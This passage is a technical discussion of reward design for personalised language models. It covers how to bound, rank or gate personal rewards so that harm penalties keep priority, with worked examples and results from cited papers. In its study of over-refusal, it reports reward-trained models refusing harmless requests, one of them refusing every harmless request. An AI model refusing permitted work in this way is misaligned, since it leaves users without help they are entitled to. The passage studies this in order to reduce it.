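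A wider interval preserves more of the strong preferences, but it raises the penalty weight λ that the builder needs. The function B · σ(4(r − r_ref)/B) has a slope of 1 at its centre for any B, so it leaves everyday preferences at about their raw size. With B = 8 and β = 1, the answers at 4 and 6 differ by a factor of 1.8, and λ must exceed 8. This higher weight also increases the penalty on borderline responses, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A blunt joke with a harm score of 0.2 would lose at least 1.6 units, several times user A's typical everyday preference.

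None of these adjustments helps a person who legitimately needs something that the harm model scores as clearly harmful. For example, a palliative-care nurse might ask what dose of a sedative becomes dangerous, and under a strict priority the model will refuse however strong the nurse's preference for an answer is. If the answer is appropriate for a nurse, the harm score is wrong and the builder has to correct it, for instance by letting the harm model take a verified professional setting into account. Raising the bound on the personal reward instead would give the same answer to anyone with a strong enough preference for it.

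## Replacing scores with ranks or win rates

A sigmoid limits how large a personal reward can be, but its output still depends on the scale of the raw rewards. Two good answers can get clearly different outputs for user A but nearly equal outputs, close to the upper limit, for user B, whose raw rewards are 12 times larger. A builder can remove this dependence by using only the order of the scores.

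### Counting the responses a user likes less

The builder collects K responses to the same prompt, called the comparison pool, and scores them with the user's personal reward. The rank reward of a response is the share of the pool that it beats, with ties counting as half:

rank reward = (responses beaten + ½ · responses tied) / K

A response that scores above 80 of 100 pool responses and below the other 20 has a rank reward of 0.8. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward and proves that no order-preserving rescaling changes it. If m is any strictly increasing function, m(r(y)) is greater than m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) is greater than r(z), so each response still scores above the same number of pool responses.

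The rescaling can differ between users and between prompts. It can multiply all the rewards by 12, add 100 to the reward for every response to one prompt, or stretch only the top of the range, as might happen when a reward model extrapolates badly. Users A and B therefore get identical rank rewards, as long as the builder uses the same pool for both. Ranking can't fix a reward model that puts responses in the wrong order.

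Since rank rewards lie between 0 and 1, the earlier guarantee for bounded rewards applies, and safety keeps priority if λ times the harm gap exceeds 1. With λ = 2, β = 0.2 and the same harm gap and reference odds as before, the chance of the harmful diet is at most 0.007% for either user. The guarantee doesn't require accurate ranks, because even a rank estimated from a single comparison lies between 0 and 1.

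### Averaging the probabilities of winning

The win-rate reward replaces each yes-or-no comparison with the Bradley-Terry probability that the user would prefer the response:

win-rate reward = average over the pool of σ( r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y_j) )

With only one pool response, this is the sigmoid reward that Fu and colleagues used. It is always between 0 and 1, so the condition on λ is the same as for ranks. Unlike ranks, however, its value depends on the scale of the original rewards.

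Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the builder compares each with the other two. The middle response has a 0.73 probability of beating the lowest and a 0.27 probability of beating the highest, for an average of 0.50. The lowest response averages 0.19 and the highest 0.81. If all the rewards are 12 times larger, the averages are 0, 0.5 and 1 to several decimal places, which are the ranks. The table adds a third user who hardly cares which response they get. Its last two columns show how much training at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst.

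| Raw rewards | User picks best over worst | Win-rate rewards | Rank rewards | Odds multiplied by (win rates) | Odds multiplied by (ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 52% | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.2 | 148 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 88% | 0.19, 0.50, 0.81 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 21 | 148 |
| 0, 12, 24 | over 99.99% | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 148 | 148 |

Going from the second row to the third multiplies the raw rewards by 12 but the difference between the best and worst win rates by only 1.6. Win rates give much less protection against differences in scale when the raw rewards are small. Going from the first row to the second multiplies the raw rewards by 20 and that difference by 16.

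### Win rates in a maze

Poddar and colleagues used win rates to train one policy for many users. They drew 1,000 comparison states at random from a set of recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, they sampled one of the user vectors that their reward model takes as input. They then gave each state in the trajectory a reward equal to its average probability of being preferred to the comparison states. They trained the policy on these labelled trajectories with Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns from stored data without trying new actions.

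In the maze comparison described earlier, win rates did better than unnormalised rewards, which also worked reasonably well. Two household-robot tasks needed no rescaling, because the robot made a single choice and took the option with the highest reward.

The team argues that preference probabilities, unlike raw rewards, are "appropriately scaled" across users. The table shows this is only partly true. Win rates do prevent one user's rewards from being many times larger than another's maximum, which may be what mattered in the maze.

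All of this policy training used simulated control tasks. The language experiments measured only how accurately reward models predict choices. On one dataset with two types of simulated user, a personalised model based on Llama-2-7B predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a pooled model. Converting rewards to win rates over a fixed pool keeps their order, so it can't change this kind of accuracy. The experiments therefore don't show whether win rates help in training a chatbot.

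A chatbot also needs a separate pool for each prompt, because comparing an answer about a diet with answers about spreadsheets would bring back the arbitrary prompt-specific shifts in the rewards. The maze could use one pool because every state belonged to the same environment.

### Estimating ranks for a language model

Researchers have tested rank rewards more extensively in language-model training, though with one reward function for everyone. Balashankar's team sampled 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and stored their scores. During training, each new response got a reward based on how many of the stored scores for its prompt it beat.

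A rank estimated this way has sampling error. The team's bound implies that, with 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that every response's estimated rank is within 0.14 of its true value. The standard error for any single response is at most 0.05. Sampling and scoring took about 29% of total training time in a run equivalent to 80 passes through the data.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models with PPO and had a larger model judge the results. At a given distance from the starting model, rank rewards gave higher win rates than the alternatives, including raw rewards, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and roughly matched the best alternative on summarisation. The judge agreed with human preferences on roughly 77% of pairs, so small differences are uncertain.

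The team also reports that calibrated reward models are more robust to spurious cues. They put "Sure" at the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then at the start of rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated model was more accurate on the test data than the ordinary one. Ranking alone can't explain this, since it never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. The improvement presumably came from training a new reward model on the calibrated scores.

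Far fewer samples can be enough. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, and only 1 or 3 for its main chat results. With a single reference response, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1. Larger pools steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference model itself. When they came from a stronger model, 1 or 3 reference responses worked nearly as well as more, because most of the stronger model's responses beat the whole pool.

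Their method, QRPO, trains the policy to match the exact solution given earlier, using one scored response at a time. This requires the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, which is normally very hard to estimate because rare high rewards dominate it. For bell-shaped raw rewards and β = 0.1, the team calculates that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. Ranks avoid this problem because responses from the reference policy have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). Using ranks also means a given β has the same effect whatever the scale of the original rewards, so a builder can use one β for all users.

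On the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, a Llama model trained with QRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on another. REBEL, a similar method that fits raw reward differences, reached 46.3% and 39.5%. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed an average of 32.7% of test cases and REBEL's passed 26.1%. With a Mistral model, QRPO still beat REBEL, but its chat results were about the same as those of the best other method. These comparisons suggest that discarding the sizes of the rewards needn't make a model worse, although REBEL and QRPO also differ in other ways.

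Adding a harm penalty makes QRPO's formula for the constant wrong, because rank minus λc is no longer spread evenly between 0 and 1. A builder would have to estimate the constant from the reference responses, including their harm scores, or use a method that doesn't need it, such as PPO or GRPO.

All users can share one pool of responses, which avoids the heavy computation of generating one for each user. If the personal reward is a weighted sum of shared components, the builder can store each response's component scores. Ranking the responses for a new user then takes only a weighted sum for each response and a sort. Some reward models write out a comparison of two responses instead of producing a score, which makes ranking slower. But *RRC* (2026) reports that one way of turning such comparisons into rank-based rewards, using anchors prepared in advance, takes about as much compute overall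 as its baseline training.

### Transformations that undo the bound

Builders sometimes apply another function to the rank, which can change how large λ has to be. For systems that return the best of several samples, Balashankar's team recommends exponentials such as e^(10u), where u is the rank. This improved win rates in that setting by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation. But e^(10u) runs from 1 to about 22,000, so using it for the personal reward would require λ times the harm gap to exceed 22,000. Another common choice, the logarithm of the rank, shares the log-sigmoid's flaw. It has no lower limit, so a safe answer that the user likes less than everything in the pool could lose any amount of reward.

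*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives a gentler transformation, which rewards the best of k attempts to keep training from concentrating on a narrow set of answers. In code generation, training on plain ranks improved the average single attempt most, but the untrained model caught up when both could make many attempts. The best-of-k transformation gave up a little of the single-attempt gain and kept more of the advantage over many attempts. According to the paper's formula, the transformed reward's range never exceeds 1, so the condition on λ still holds.

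Their derivation assumes that ties are negligible, which isn't true of all rewards. In their code-generation task, the reward is the share of tests passed, and many programs may pass none. If 60 of 100 pool programs pass no tests, another program that passes none gets a rank of 0.3 if ties count as half a win, or 0.6 if they count as full wins, as the team counts them. Personal rewards rarely tie unless the builder has clipped or rounded them.

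### How the pool distorts preferences

The main weakness of ranks, which standardised rewards share, is that they treat near-indifference as a strong preference. The user in the table's first row picks the best response over the worst only 52% of the time, yet training on ranks multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the worst by 148.

The pool also determines how much differences between answers affect the reward. If it consists mostly of refusals, nearly every helpful answer gets a rank close to 1, and the reward hardly distinguishes between them. If it contains many harmful answers that the user likes, the safe answers share only the lower part of the range. For example, if half the pool is harmful and the user prefers that half to everything else, all the safe answers rank at or below 0.5. A builder can leave clearly harmful responses out of the pool so that the safe answers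 spread over the full range, but a harmful answer can still rank at 1.

A less obvious problem is that adding near-identical options, or clones, can change which option wins. The rank reward is the score that one voter gives under the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for each option ranked below it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains the problem using a choice between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. Suppose three of five people prefer the Indian restaurant, which wins by 3 points to 2. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor, that floor beats the Indian restaurant by 7 points to 6.

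The same thing can happen in a comparison pool. Suppose one safe answer beats 4 of 10 pool responses and another beats 5, so their ranks are 0.4 and 0.5. If the builder adds 90 near-copies of the one pool response that lies between them, the ranks become 0.04 and 0.95. At β = 0.2, the preference now multiplies the odds by about 95 instead of 1.6, although neither answer has changed and the user has expressed no new opinion.

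A cautious reference policy could easily produce such a pool by writing the same refusal in dozens of slightly different ways. The builder can remove near-duplicates or count each cluster of them once, but a rank would then lose the simple meaning it has among unfiltered samples, which is the chance of beating a response drawn from the reference policy. Near-duplicates can also affect the personal reward before any ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons isn't robust to them, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that they can alter the rewards of individual responses.

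To avoid needing a separate pool, a builder might rank each response against the others in its GRPO training group, but then the pool changes along with the policy. Once all the responses in a group are about equally good, ranks magnify whatever differences remain. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a response's reward depends on its group, GRPO favours responses that lower the rewards of the others. On a benchmark of survey opinions, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and ended further from human opinion than the untrained model. With plain ranks the effect is harmless. One response can gain only what the others lose, so the effect just makes the update slightly larger. It could do damage if the builder added a bonus for varied answers.

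### Why the harm score should stay absolute

Ranking the harm score as well as the personal reward puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but a harm rank measures only how harmful a response is compared with the others in the pool.

Suppose every response in the pool is a harmless pancake recipe, with harm scores between −3.0 and −2.5. Ranking gives the recipe at −2.5 the full penalty, as if it were dangerous. With λ = 2, if two recipes' harm ranks differ by more than half the pool, the difference in their penalties outweighs the user's strongest possible preference. Noise in the harm model can therefore override the user's taste, as it can with standardised harm scores.

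In a pool where every response is harmful, with scores from 3 to 8, the response at 3 gets no penalty. A refusal with a score of −2 gets no penalty either, so no value of λ can put the refusal ahead. In a mixed pool of 100 ranked responses, a safe response and a harmful one next to it differ in harm rank by only 0.01, so λ would have to exceed 100 to guarantee the right order.

*CoRPO* (2025) describes a similar error in training on tasks with right and wrong answers. Under GRPO, a wrong answer earns a positive advantage if it scores above its group's average. This is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most answers fail. A fixed threshold for harm avoids the equivalent mistake because a dangerous answer's harm score doesn't depend on the other answers in the pool.

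Balashankar's team ranked harmlessness in a separate experiment where it was the only reward, so the harm gap didn't have to be large enough to offset a personal preference.

### When to prefer ranks to a sigmoid

Ranks work better than raw scores when the reward model orders a user's responses well but the sizes of its scores are unreliable. They also separate good answers that a sigmoid would push together. In the earlier example, two answers with centred rewards of 4 and 6 were only 0.016 apart after the sigmoid. If 20 of 100 pool responses fall between them, their ranks are 0.2 apart. At β = 0.2, the preference for the higher-scoring answer then multiplies its odds over the other by 2.7 instead of 1.08, so a small error in the harm score is much less likely to reverse that preference.

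A sigmoid needs only one comparison response per prompt and keeps weak preferences weak. It therefore better suits people with few recorded choices, whose estimated rewards are often close together and uncertain in order. Win rates over a larger pool of responses are a reasonable compromise if such a pool is practical, since they stay near 0.5 for almost indifferent users and approach ranks when the reward differences are large. A builder could start each user on the sigmoid and switch to ranks once held-out choices show that the reward model reliably orders that user's responses. Both rewards have a width of 1, so the switch doesn't require a new λ.

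## Fitting the weight, or replacing the sum with a gate

Bounding or ranking changes only the personal reward. A builder can also fit the safety term to examples of which response should come first. A more drastic option is to replace the sum with a gate, a rule under which the personal reward stops counting once a response is too harmful.

### Fitting the safety term to a reward model

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a fitted sum that they developed at OpenAI. They start with a reward model for helpfulness alone, whose training data contains no unsafe requests. To this they add a safety term built from about twenty features of a response, most of them simple statements such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that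 each statement is true. The total reward is

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w_1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_N·φ_N(x, y)

where each φ_i is a feature and w_i is its weight. This is still an additive penalty, with the weighted features in the place of −λc. The difference is that the builder doesn't choose a λ. Fitting the weights determines both how bad each feature is and how much helpfulness it cancels.

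The fit needs a policy that lays down the right response to each kind of request. The team's policy asked for a plain refusal of criminal advice, a gentler one for someone considering self-harm, and a full answer to harmless requests that only sound dangerous. A model then wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental, say, or illogical) and one response that complies. For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the team minimised a hinge loss:

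max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once a is ahead by at least 1, and below that it grows with the shortfall. The team also added a small penalty on large weights, so making the safety term much stronger than the examples require would not improve the fit. About 300 prompts of each kind were enough, and with so few weights to learn, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

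The builder can check the result before training any policy, by counting how often a worse response outscores the ideal one on held-out prompts. With the largest grader this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for requests that call for a plain refusal, 0.5% for those that call for a gentle one and 1.5% for harmless requests. (A later section uses error rates of this kind as an audit.)

### One fit per user, or one scale for everyone

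Take a pair in which a is safe and b is harmful. Moving the learned rewards to one side shows that the hinge loss is zero only if

safety-term gap ≥ 1 + preference gap

where the safety-term gap is the safe response's safety term minus the harmful one's. The preference gap belongs to one particular reward model, which is why Mu and colleagues list the reward model that training will use among the inputs to the fit.

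In the earlier diet example, user A's preference gap of 1 requires a safety-term gap of 2, and user B's gap of 12 requires 13. If the builder fits the term to A and reuses it for B, the near-starvation diet comes out 10 points ahead. Reusing B's term for A keeps A safe, but with a margin of 12 points instead of the intended 1, and the excess also penalizes responses that are only slightly doubtful.

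A margin of 1 is modest. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and β is 1, a policy trained on a pair that just meets the margin still gives the harmful response 27% of the time. Unlike the hinge loss, the earlier formula for the required weight accounts for the reference odds and β.

The builder can fit a separate term for each user without recomputing the grader's features, because they don't depend on the user and can be stored. Each new user needs only personal reward scores for a few thousand stored responses and a short fit. The builder has to repeat the scoring and the fit whenever the personal reward changes.

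The harder problem is that a fit covers only the pairs in its data. If B's largest preference gap in the fitting set is 3.6, a safety-term gap of 4.6 satisfies every example, and the held-out error rate is low if the held-out prompts resemble the others. The diet question still goes wrong, because its preference gap is 12. Bounding the personal reward to a width of 1 avoids this, since no preference gap can then exceed 1. A safety-term gap of 2 on every clearly harmful response is enough for all users and prompts, so one fit can serve everybody.

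The team fitted a term to more than one reward model. One, trained on human safety labels, made the policy refuse far too much. Adding a rule-based term raised the share of harmless requests that the policy answered from 75% to 92%, while the share of its responses free of disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. So the method can correct a reward model that is too cautious as well as one that is too permissive. However, the paper reports no test of a single set of weights on rewards of different scales, so the same weights might not suit both.

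### What a larger weight costs

In the main experiment, the team compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
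| With the fitted rule-based term | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The version trained on human labels never produced disallowed content here, but it refused about one harmless request in seven, including one for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The judges' sample included only 70 requests that called for refusal, so the team also ran automated checks on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The share of safe responses was 69% for the first version, 99.8% for the second and 96% for the third.

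An earlier version trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation, which also gave it a perfect safety score. The annotators gave too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of that reward model's training set.

To see what fitting contributes, Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand. They sorted responses into five classes and gave them evenly spaced values, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. They tested these values both unchanged and multiplied by 10. These runs used a smaller model and automated grading.

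| Safety term | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The appendix with these figures seems to have the headings of its safety and refusal columns the wrong way round. The order used here agrees with the main results and with the paper's own discussion of the hand-set weights.)

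Multiplying the weights by 10 cut disallowed content from 3.8% of responses to 1.4%. Needless refusals rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, but with standard errors of about 1.5 points each, that rise could be noise. The increase is clearer in comparison with the fitted weights, which produced 6.3% needless refusals. The heaviest weights roughly doubled that rate and improved safety by about four points.

In a personalised system, a single λ large enough for the user with the largest reward scale would cause more refusals for other users, which is the main argument against choosing one. The hand-set weights also didn't eliminate disallowed content, even at ten times their original size.

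### A weight that moves during training

An older idea is to let training find the weight, as Safe RLHF did in 2023 when it outperformed the seven fixed weights described earlier. While the policy's average harm score is above the limit, λ rises, and once the average is within the limit, λ falls again so that the policy doesn't become needlessly cautious. After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of responses that human annotators marked as harmful had dropped from 53% to 2.5%. (That result compares the final model with the untrained one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting λ.)

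Adjusting λ saves the builder from searching for a value, but a single λ adjusted for the whole population can settle too low to protect some users. Suppose 99 users like A and one like B all ask the diet question at λ = 5. Users like A get the harmful answer 0.02% of the time and the user like B gets it 92% of the time, so the average is 0.9%. If the limit were 1%, the adjustment would not raise λ.

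Giving each user a separate λ would help. The limit would then apply to that user's own average, and the builder could test whether the policy meets it with the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. This method trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm, the average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then tests the policy on held-out prompts and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm score is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and the test responses average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 responses, the 95% bound is about 0.16, so the policy fails. With 400, the bound is about −0.17, so it passes. A user whose policy fails can keep the reference policy. The limit still applies only to the average, so individual responses can exceed it.

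### Switching to the safety score

A gate removes the exchange rate between preference and harm, at least on one side of a line. Meta used an early one to train Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model. Meta had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, where a higher safety score means a safer response. For each response, training used

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a flag as likely to elicit unsafe content or the safety score was below 0.15
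- the helpfulness score, otherwise.

On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision 0.89), but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). The other 45% would have passed as ordinary responses unless the prompt was flagged. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but also more harmless ones.

In a personalised version, the personal reward would replace the helpfulness score. Users A and B would then get identical rewards on every flagged prompt, whatever their reward scales. But the reward would not reflect users' preferences on those prompts, even between two equally safe answers that differ only in length.

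On prompts without a flag, the rule can still rank a harmful response above a safe one, because it compares the harmful response's safety score with the safe response's personal reward, and nothing keeps the first below the second. Suppose a user strongly dislikes the safe answer, so its personal reward is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the harmful answer has a safety score of 0.14. The harmful answer is below the safety threshold, so it gets 0.14 and outranks the safe one. Meta also converted the scores back to an unbounded scale before training, which would widen such a gap for a user with extreme dislikes. If the builder keeps the personal reward between 0 and 1 and subtracts 1 from every score on the unsafe side, no unsafe response can outrank a permitted one.

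With that repair, the switch also works when every response in a training group is harmful. It ranks the responses by safety score alone, so training favours the least harmful one instead of the one the user likes most.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different route for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and use

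reward = h · s

A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Indirect help also raises the helpfulness score, such as clearly explaining why the model can't answer and offering a safer alternative, so a good refusal can earn a high reward.

The aim was to judge responses instead of requests. The paper describes two wordings of the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse bad requests, answered one wording in full and refused the other, because only that one sounded malicious.

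The controlled experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned from the product. Both answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each, and another model graded the answers. The product-trained model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones, though slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

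Human reviewers, who used their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the product-trained model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They considered a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They found the product-trained model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders found the two models equally safe and rated the product-trained model half a point higher on helpfulness.

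These results are good evidence for scoring what a response contains. They provide little evidence about whether multiplying rewards works better than adding them, because the comparison was with refusal training, not an additive reward. The second model was also trained to write partial answers before reinforcement learning began, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward formula.

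### Where a product stops being a gate

A product acts as a strict gate only at s = 0. In between, it trades safety for helpfulness much as a sum does.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Full answer with a borderline violation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with no useful content | 0 | 1 | 0 |

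The borderline answer gets a higher reward than the cautious one. This may be acceptable for minor violations, but the builder must be sure that nothing dangerous scores 0.5. The last two rows tie, so the reward doesn't favor the empty refusal over the severe violation. OpenAI's version prevents this tie by giving credit for indirect help. If a builder replaces h with a personal reward, that protection disappears for users who hate being refused.

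The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so h · s ranks responses exactly as log h + log s does. When h and s are sigmoids of learned rewards, this is the log-sigmoid sum from the section on bounding, and it has the same flaw, because a user's dislike of the safe answer can lower that answer's score without limit.

A floor under helpfulness closes the gap. If the builder rescales the personal reward to run from 0.5 to 1, a fully safe response scores at least 0.5, and a response with a safety score below 0.5 always scores lower. The floor halves the range left for preferences, so β has to be lowered too. It would probably need lowering anyway, since a severe violation scores 0, only 0.5 below the least-liked safe answer. At β = 0.2, that difference divides the odds of the violation by only 12.

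Raw Bradley-Terry rewards are unsuitable for a product because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a safe answer has a personal reward of 1 and s = 1, and a riskier one has a personal reward of 3 and s = 0.4. The products are 1 and 1.2, so the riskier answer wins. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the user's predicted choices unchanged, but the products become 11 and 5.2, so the safe answer wins. Differences in scale between users don't cause this problem. If B's rewards are exactly 12 times A's, B's products are also 12 times larger and their order doesn't change, whereas with a sum it could.

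Negative rewards are worse, because multiplying them by a low s raises them toward 0. If a user dislikes two answers equally, at −2 each, a safe one scores −2 and a severe violation scores 0, so the violation ranks higher. Rewards with no upper limit also cause a problem. A response that the reward model extrapolates to 12 scores 1.2 even at s = 0.1, enough to beat a safe answer at 1.

### Gating on the request

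Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, apply the gate before the model has written anything. Each training prompt carries a label, harmful or benign. On a harmful prompt, the model earns a reward for refusing and for setting out its safety reasoning first in the required format. Helpfulness plays no part. On a benign prompt, refusing costs reward, and an answer earns a helpfulness bonus if its score is above the average for its group:

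bonus = max(z, 0)

where z is the standardised helpfulness score. Below-average answers get nothing, so a mediocre but safe answer never earns a negative bonus that could interfere with the safety reward.

The method needed only the labels, a check for stock refusal phrases and fewer than 200 training steps. It cut the success rate of one automated attack on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68% to 5%, and the model answered 91% of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, up from 89%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 93% of these questions, down from 96%. Maths scores improved for both Qwen models but dropped by 8 points for a small Llama model.

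When the team removed the helpfulness bonus in an ablation, general ability fell and safety did not improve. This is expected with a gate, because the bonus applies only when the request is not harmful.

A builder could replace the helpfulness score with a personal reward. The team sampled eight responses per prompt, so the bonus could never exceed √7, or about 2.6, and A and B would get the same bonus. But this gate would not protect user B on the diet question. Wanting to lose weight before a wedding is a benign request, and a labeller would very likely mark it as benign. The personal reward would then apply in full, refusing would lower the reward, and no part of the formula would depend on whether the answer recommends starvation.

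Request labels are also uncertain. In the rule-based project, automatic labels for the right kind of response agreed with human ones 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the kind. Mu and colleagues also tried ignoring the helpfulness reward on all safety-related prompts, leaving only the rule-based term. Safety was about the same, at 94.1% instead of 94.5%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, a difference close to the noise. Ignoring the helpfulness reward didn't help in this experiment, presumably because the fitted rule-based term already outweighed it. It might help more with a personal reward as large as B's.

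### When to trade and when to gate

The best argument for a soft trade is that the harm model makes mistakes. Safe RLHF's harm score had the correct sign for 86% of test responses. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and that 100 of every 10,000 responses are harmful. A gate at zero would then block 86 harmful responses and 1,386 harmless ones, so 94% of the blocked responses would be harmless. Under a sum, a harmless response with a slightly positive harm score loses only a little reward, and a user who really wants it can still get it.

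The rule-based experiments support this worry. With smaller, less accurate graders, the policy stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. The smallest grader led to the wrong ranking in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, compared with 5% for requests that called for a plain refusal.

A graded penalty also handles borderline harm better than a yes/no gate. Two nearly identical jokes may fall on opposite sides of a gate's threshold, and it is hard to justify allowing one and forbidding the other regardless of the user's preferences. A graded penalty rewards the policy for making an answer even somewhat less harmful. A gate rewards a reduction in harm only if it brings the answer below the threshold, and it doesn't penalize the harm that remains.

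A gate, however, depends only on whether a response crosses the harm threshold, and Safe RLHF's harm model was more accurate at classifying that than at measuring the degree of harm. A gate also doesn't require an estimate of how large a user's rewards might be, which fails for B. As explained earlier, a large personal reward isn't reliable evidence of need.

The false alarms don't rule out a gate either, since they have to be weighed against the harm. If blocking a harmless response costs V and allowing a harmful one costs L, blocking is the better choice when the probability of harm is above

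V / (V + L)

With equal costs the line is at 50%. If a missed harm is 99 times as costly as a needless refusal, it is at 1%, and a builder should accept many false alarms. One threshold for rudeness and weapons alike would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. (Harm scores aren't probabilities, so the builder has to calibrate them first.)

Most systems will need both forms. Let p be a personal reward between 0 and 1, and let c be a harm score for which 0 or less is safe and 1 or more is clearly harmful. One combined score is

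p − 0.5 · max(c, 0), if c is below 1

−0.5 − c, if c is 1 or above

A blunt joke with a harm score of 0.2 loses 0.1, so it still scores higher than a harmless response for a user who prefers it by more than a tenth of the scale. A clearly harmful response scores at most −1.5 for any user, while a safe one scores at least 0. At β = 0.2, that difference divides the odds of the harmful response by at least 1,800. Among clearly harmful responses, the personal reward has no influence and the less harmful one always scores higher.

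If the harm model wrongly rates a dangerous answer at 0.3, the combined score can't correct that error. For some kinds of harm, a gate works better than a sum.

| Kind of harm | Example | Form that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and largely a matter of taste | Sarcasm, swearing | A sum with a modest weight and a bounded personal reward |
| Dependent on detail or missing warnings | Crash diets, medicine doses, computer security | The combined score, or a product with a floor, applied to the response and not the request |
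| Dependent on how the model declines | Replies to someone considering self-harm | A gate on disallowed content, with fitted rule-based terms to rank the permitted replies |
| Severe or irreversible | Weapons instructions, sexual content involving children | A gate that closes at a low probability of harm |
| Mild, on topics where the harm model is often wrong | Slang, dialects, dark fiction | A small graded penalty, with a gate only where the harm model is confident |

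## Testing whether safety keeps priority for every user

A bound, a rank or a gate keeps safety first only if the builder implements it correctly and the harm model detects harmful responses. Training may also produce a policy that differs from what the formulas predict. A builder therefore needs to test the system user by user, because the users with the largest personal rewards may be too few to change an average much.

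### Scoring responses before training

If the penalty is too weak for a user, the scores show it before the builder has trained any policy.

1. Collect prompts that people might answer harmfully, and write several safe and several clearly harmful responses to each. The sets of ideal, flawed and harmful responses that Mu and colleagues used for fitting are a good pattern. People should decide which responses are harmful, because the harm model can't reveal its own mistakes.
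2. Score every response with the harm model and with each user's personal reward, in exactly the form that training will use.
3. For every pair of a harmful and a safe response to the same prompt, calculate the margin, λ · harm gap − preference gap.
4. Record each user's smallest margin and the pair that produced it. Report the share of users whose smallest margin is below zero.

On the diet question, with λ = 5 and a harm gap of 1, the margin is 4 for user A and −7 for user B.

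The safe responses should vary in style. If the builder adds a safe diet answer that is as direct as the harmful one but includes caveats, only the caveats separate the two, so B's preference gap falls from 12 to 4.8 and the margin becomes 0.2. B's taste for directness therefore caused much of the problem, and a policy that can write direct safe answers would serve B better. The set should also include a bare refusal, which many users will like least.

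Adding pairs can lower a user's smallest margin but never raise it, so results are comparable only if every user and every version of the system is tested on the same pairs. Someone should also read the pairs that fail, because a single mislabelled response can push every user's smallest margin below zero.

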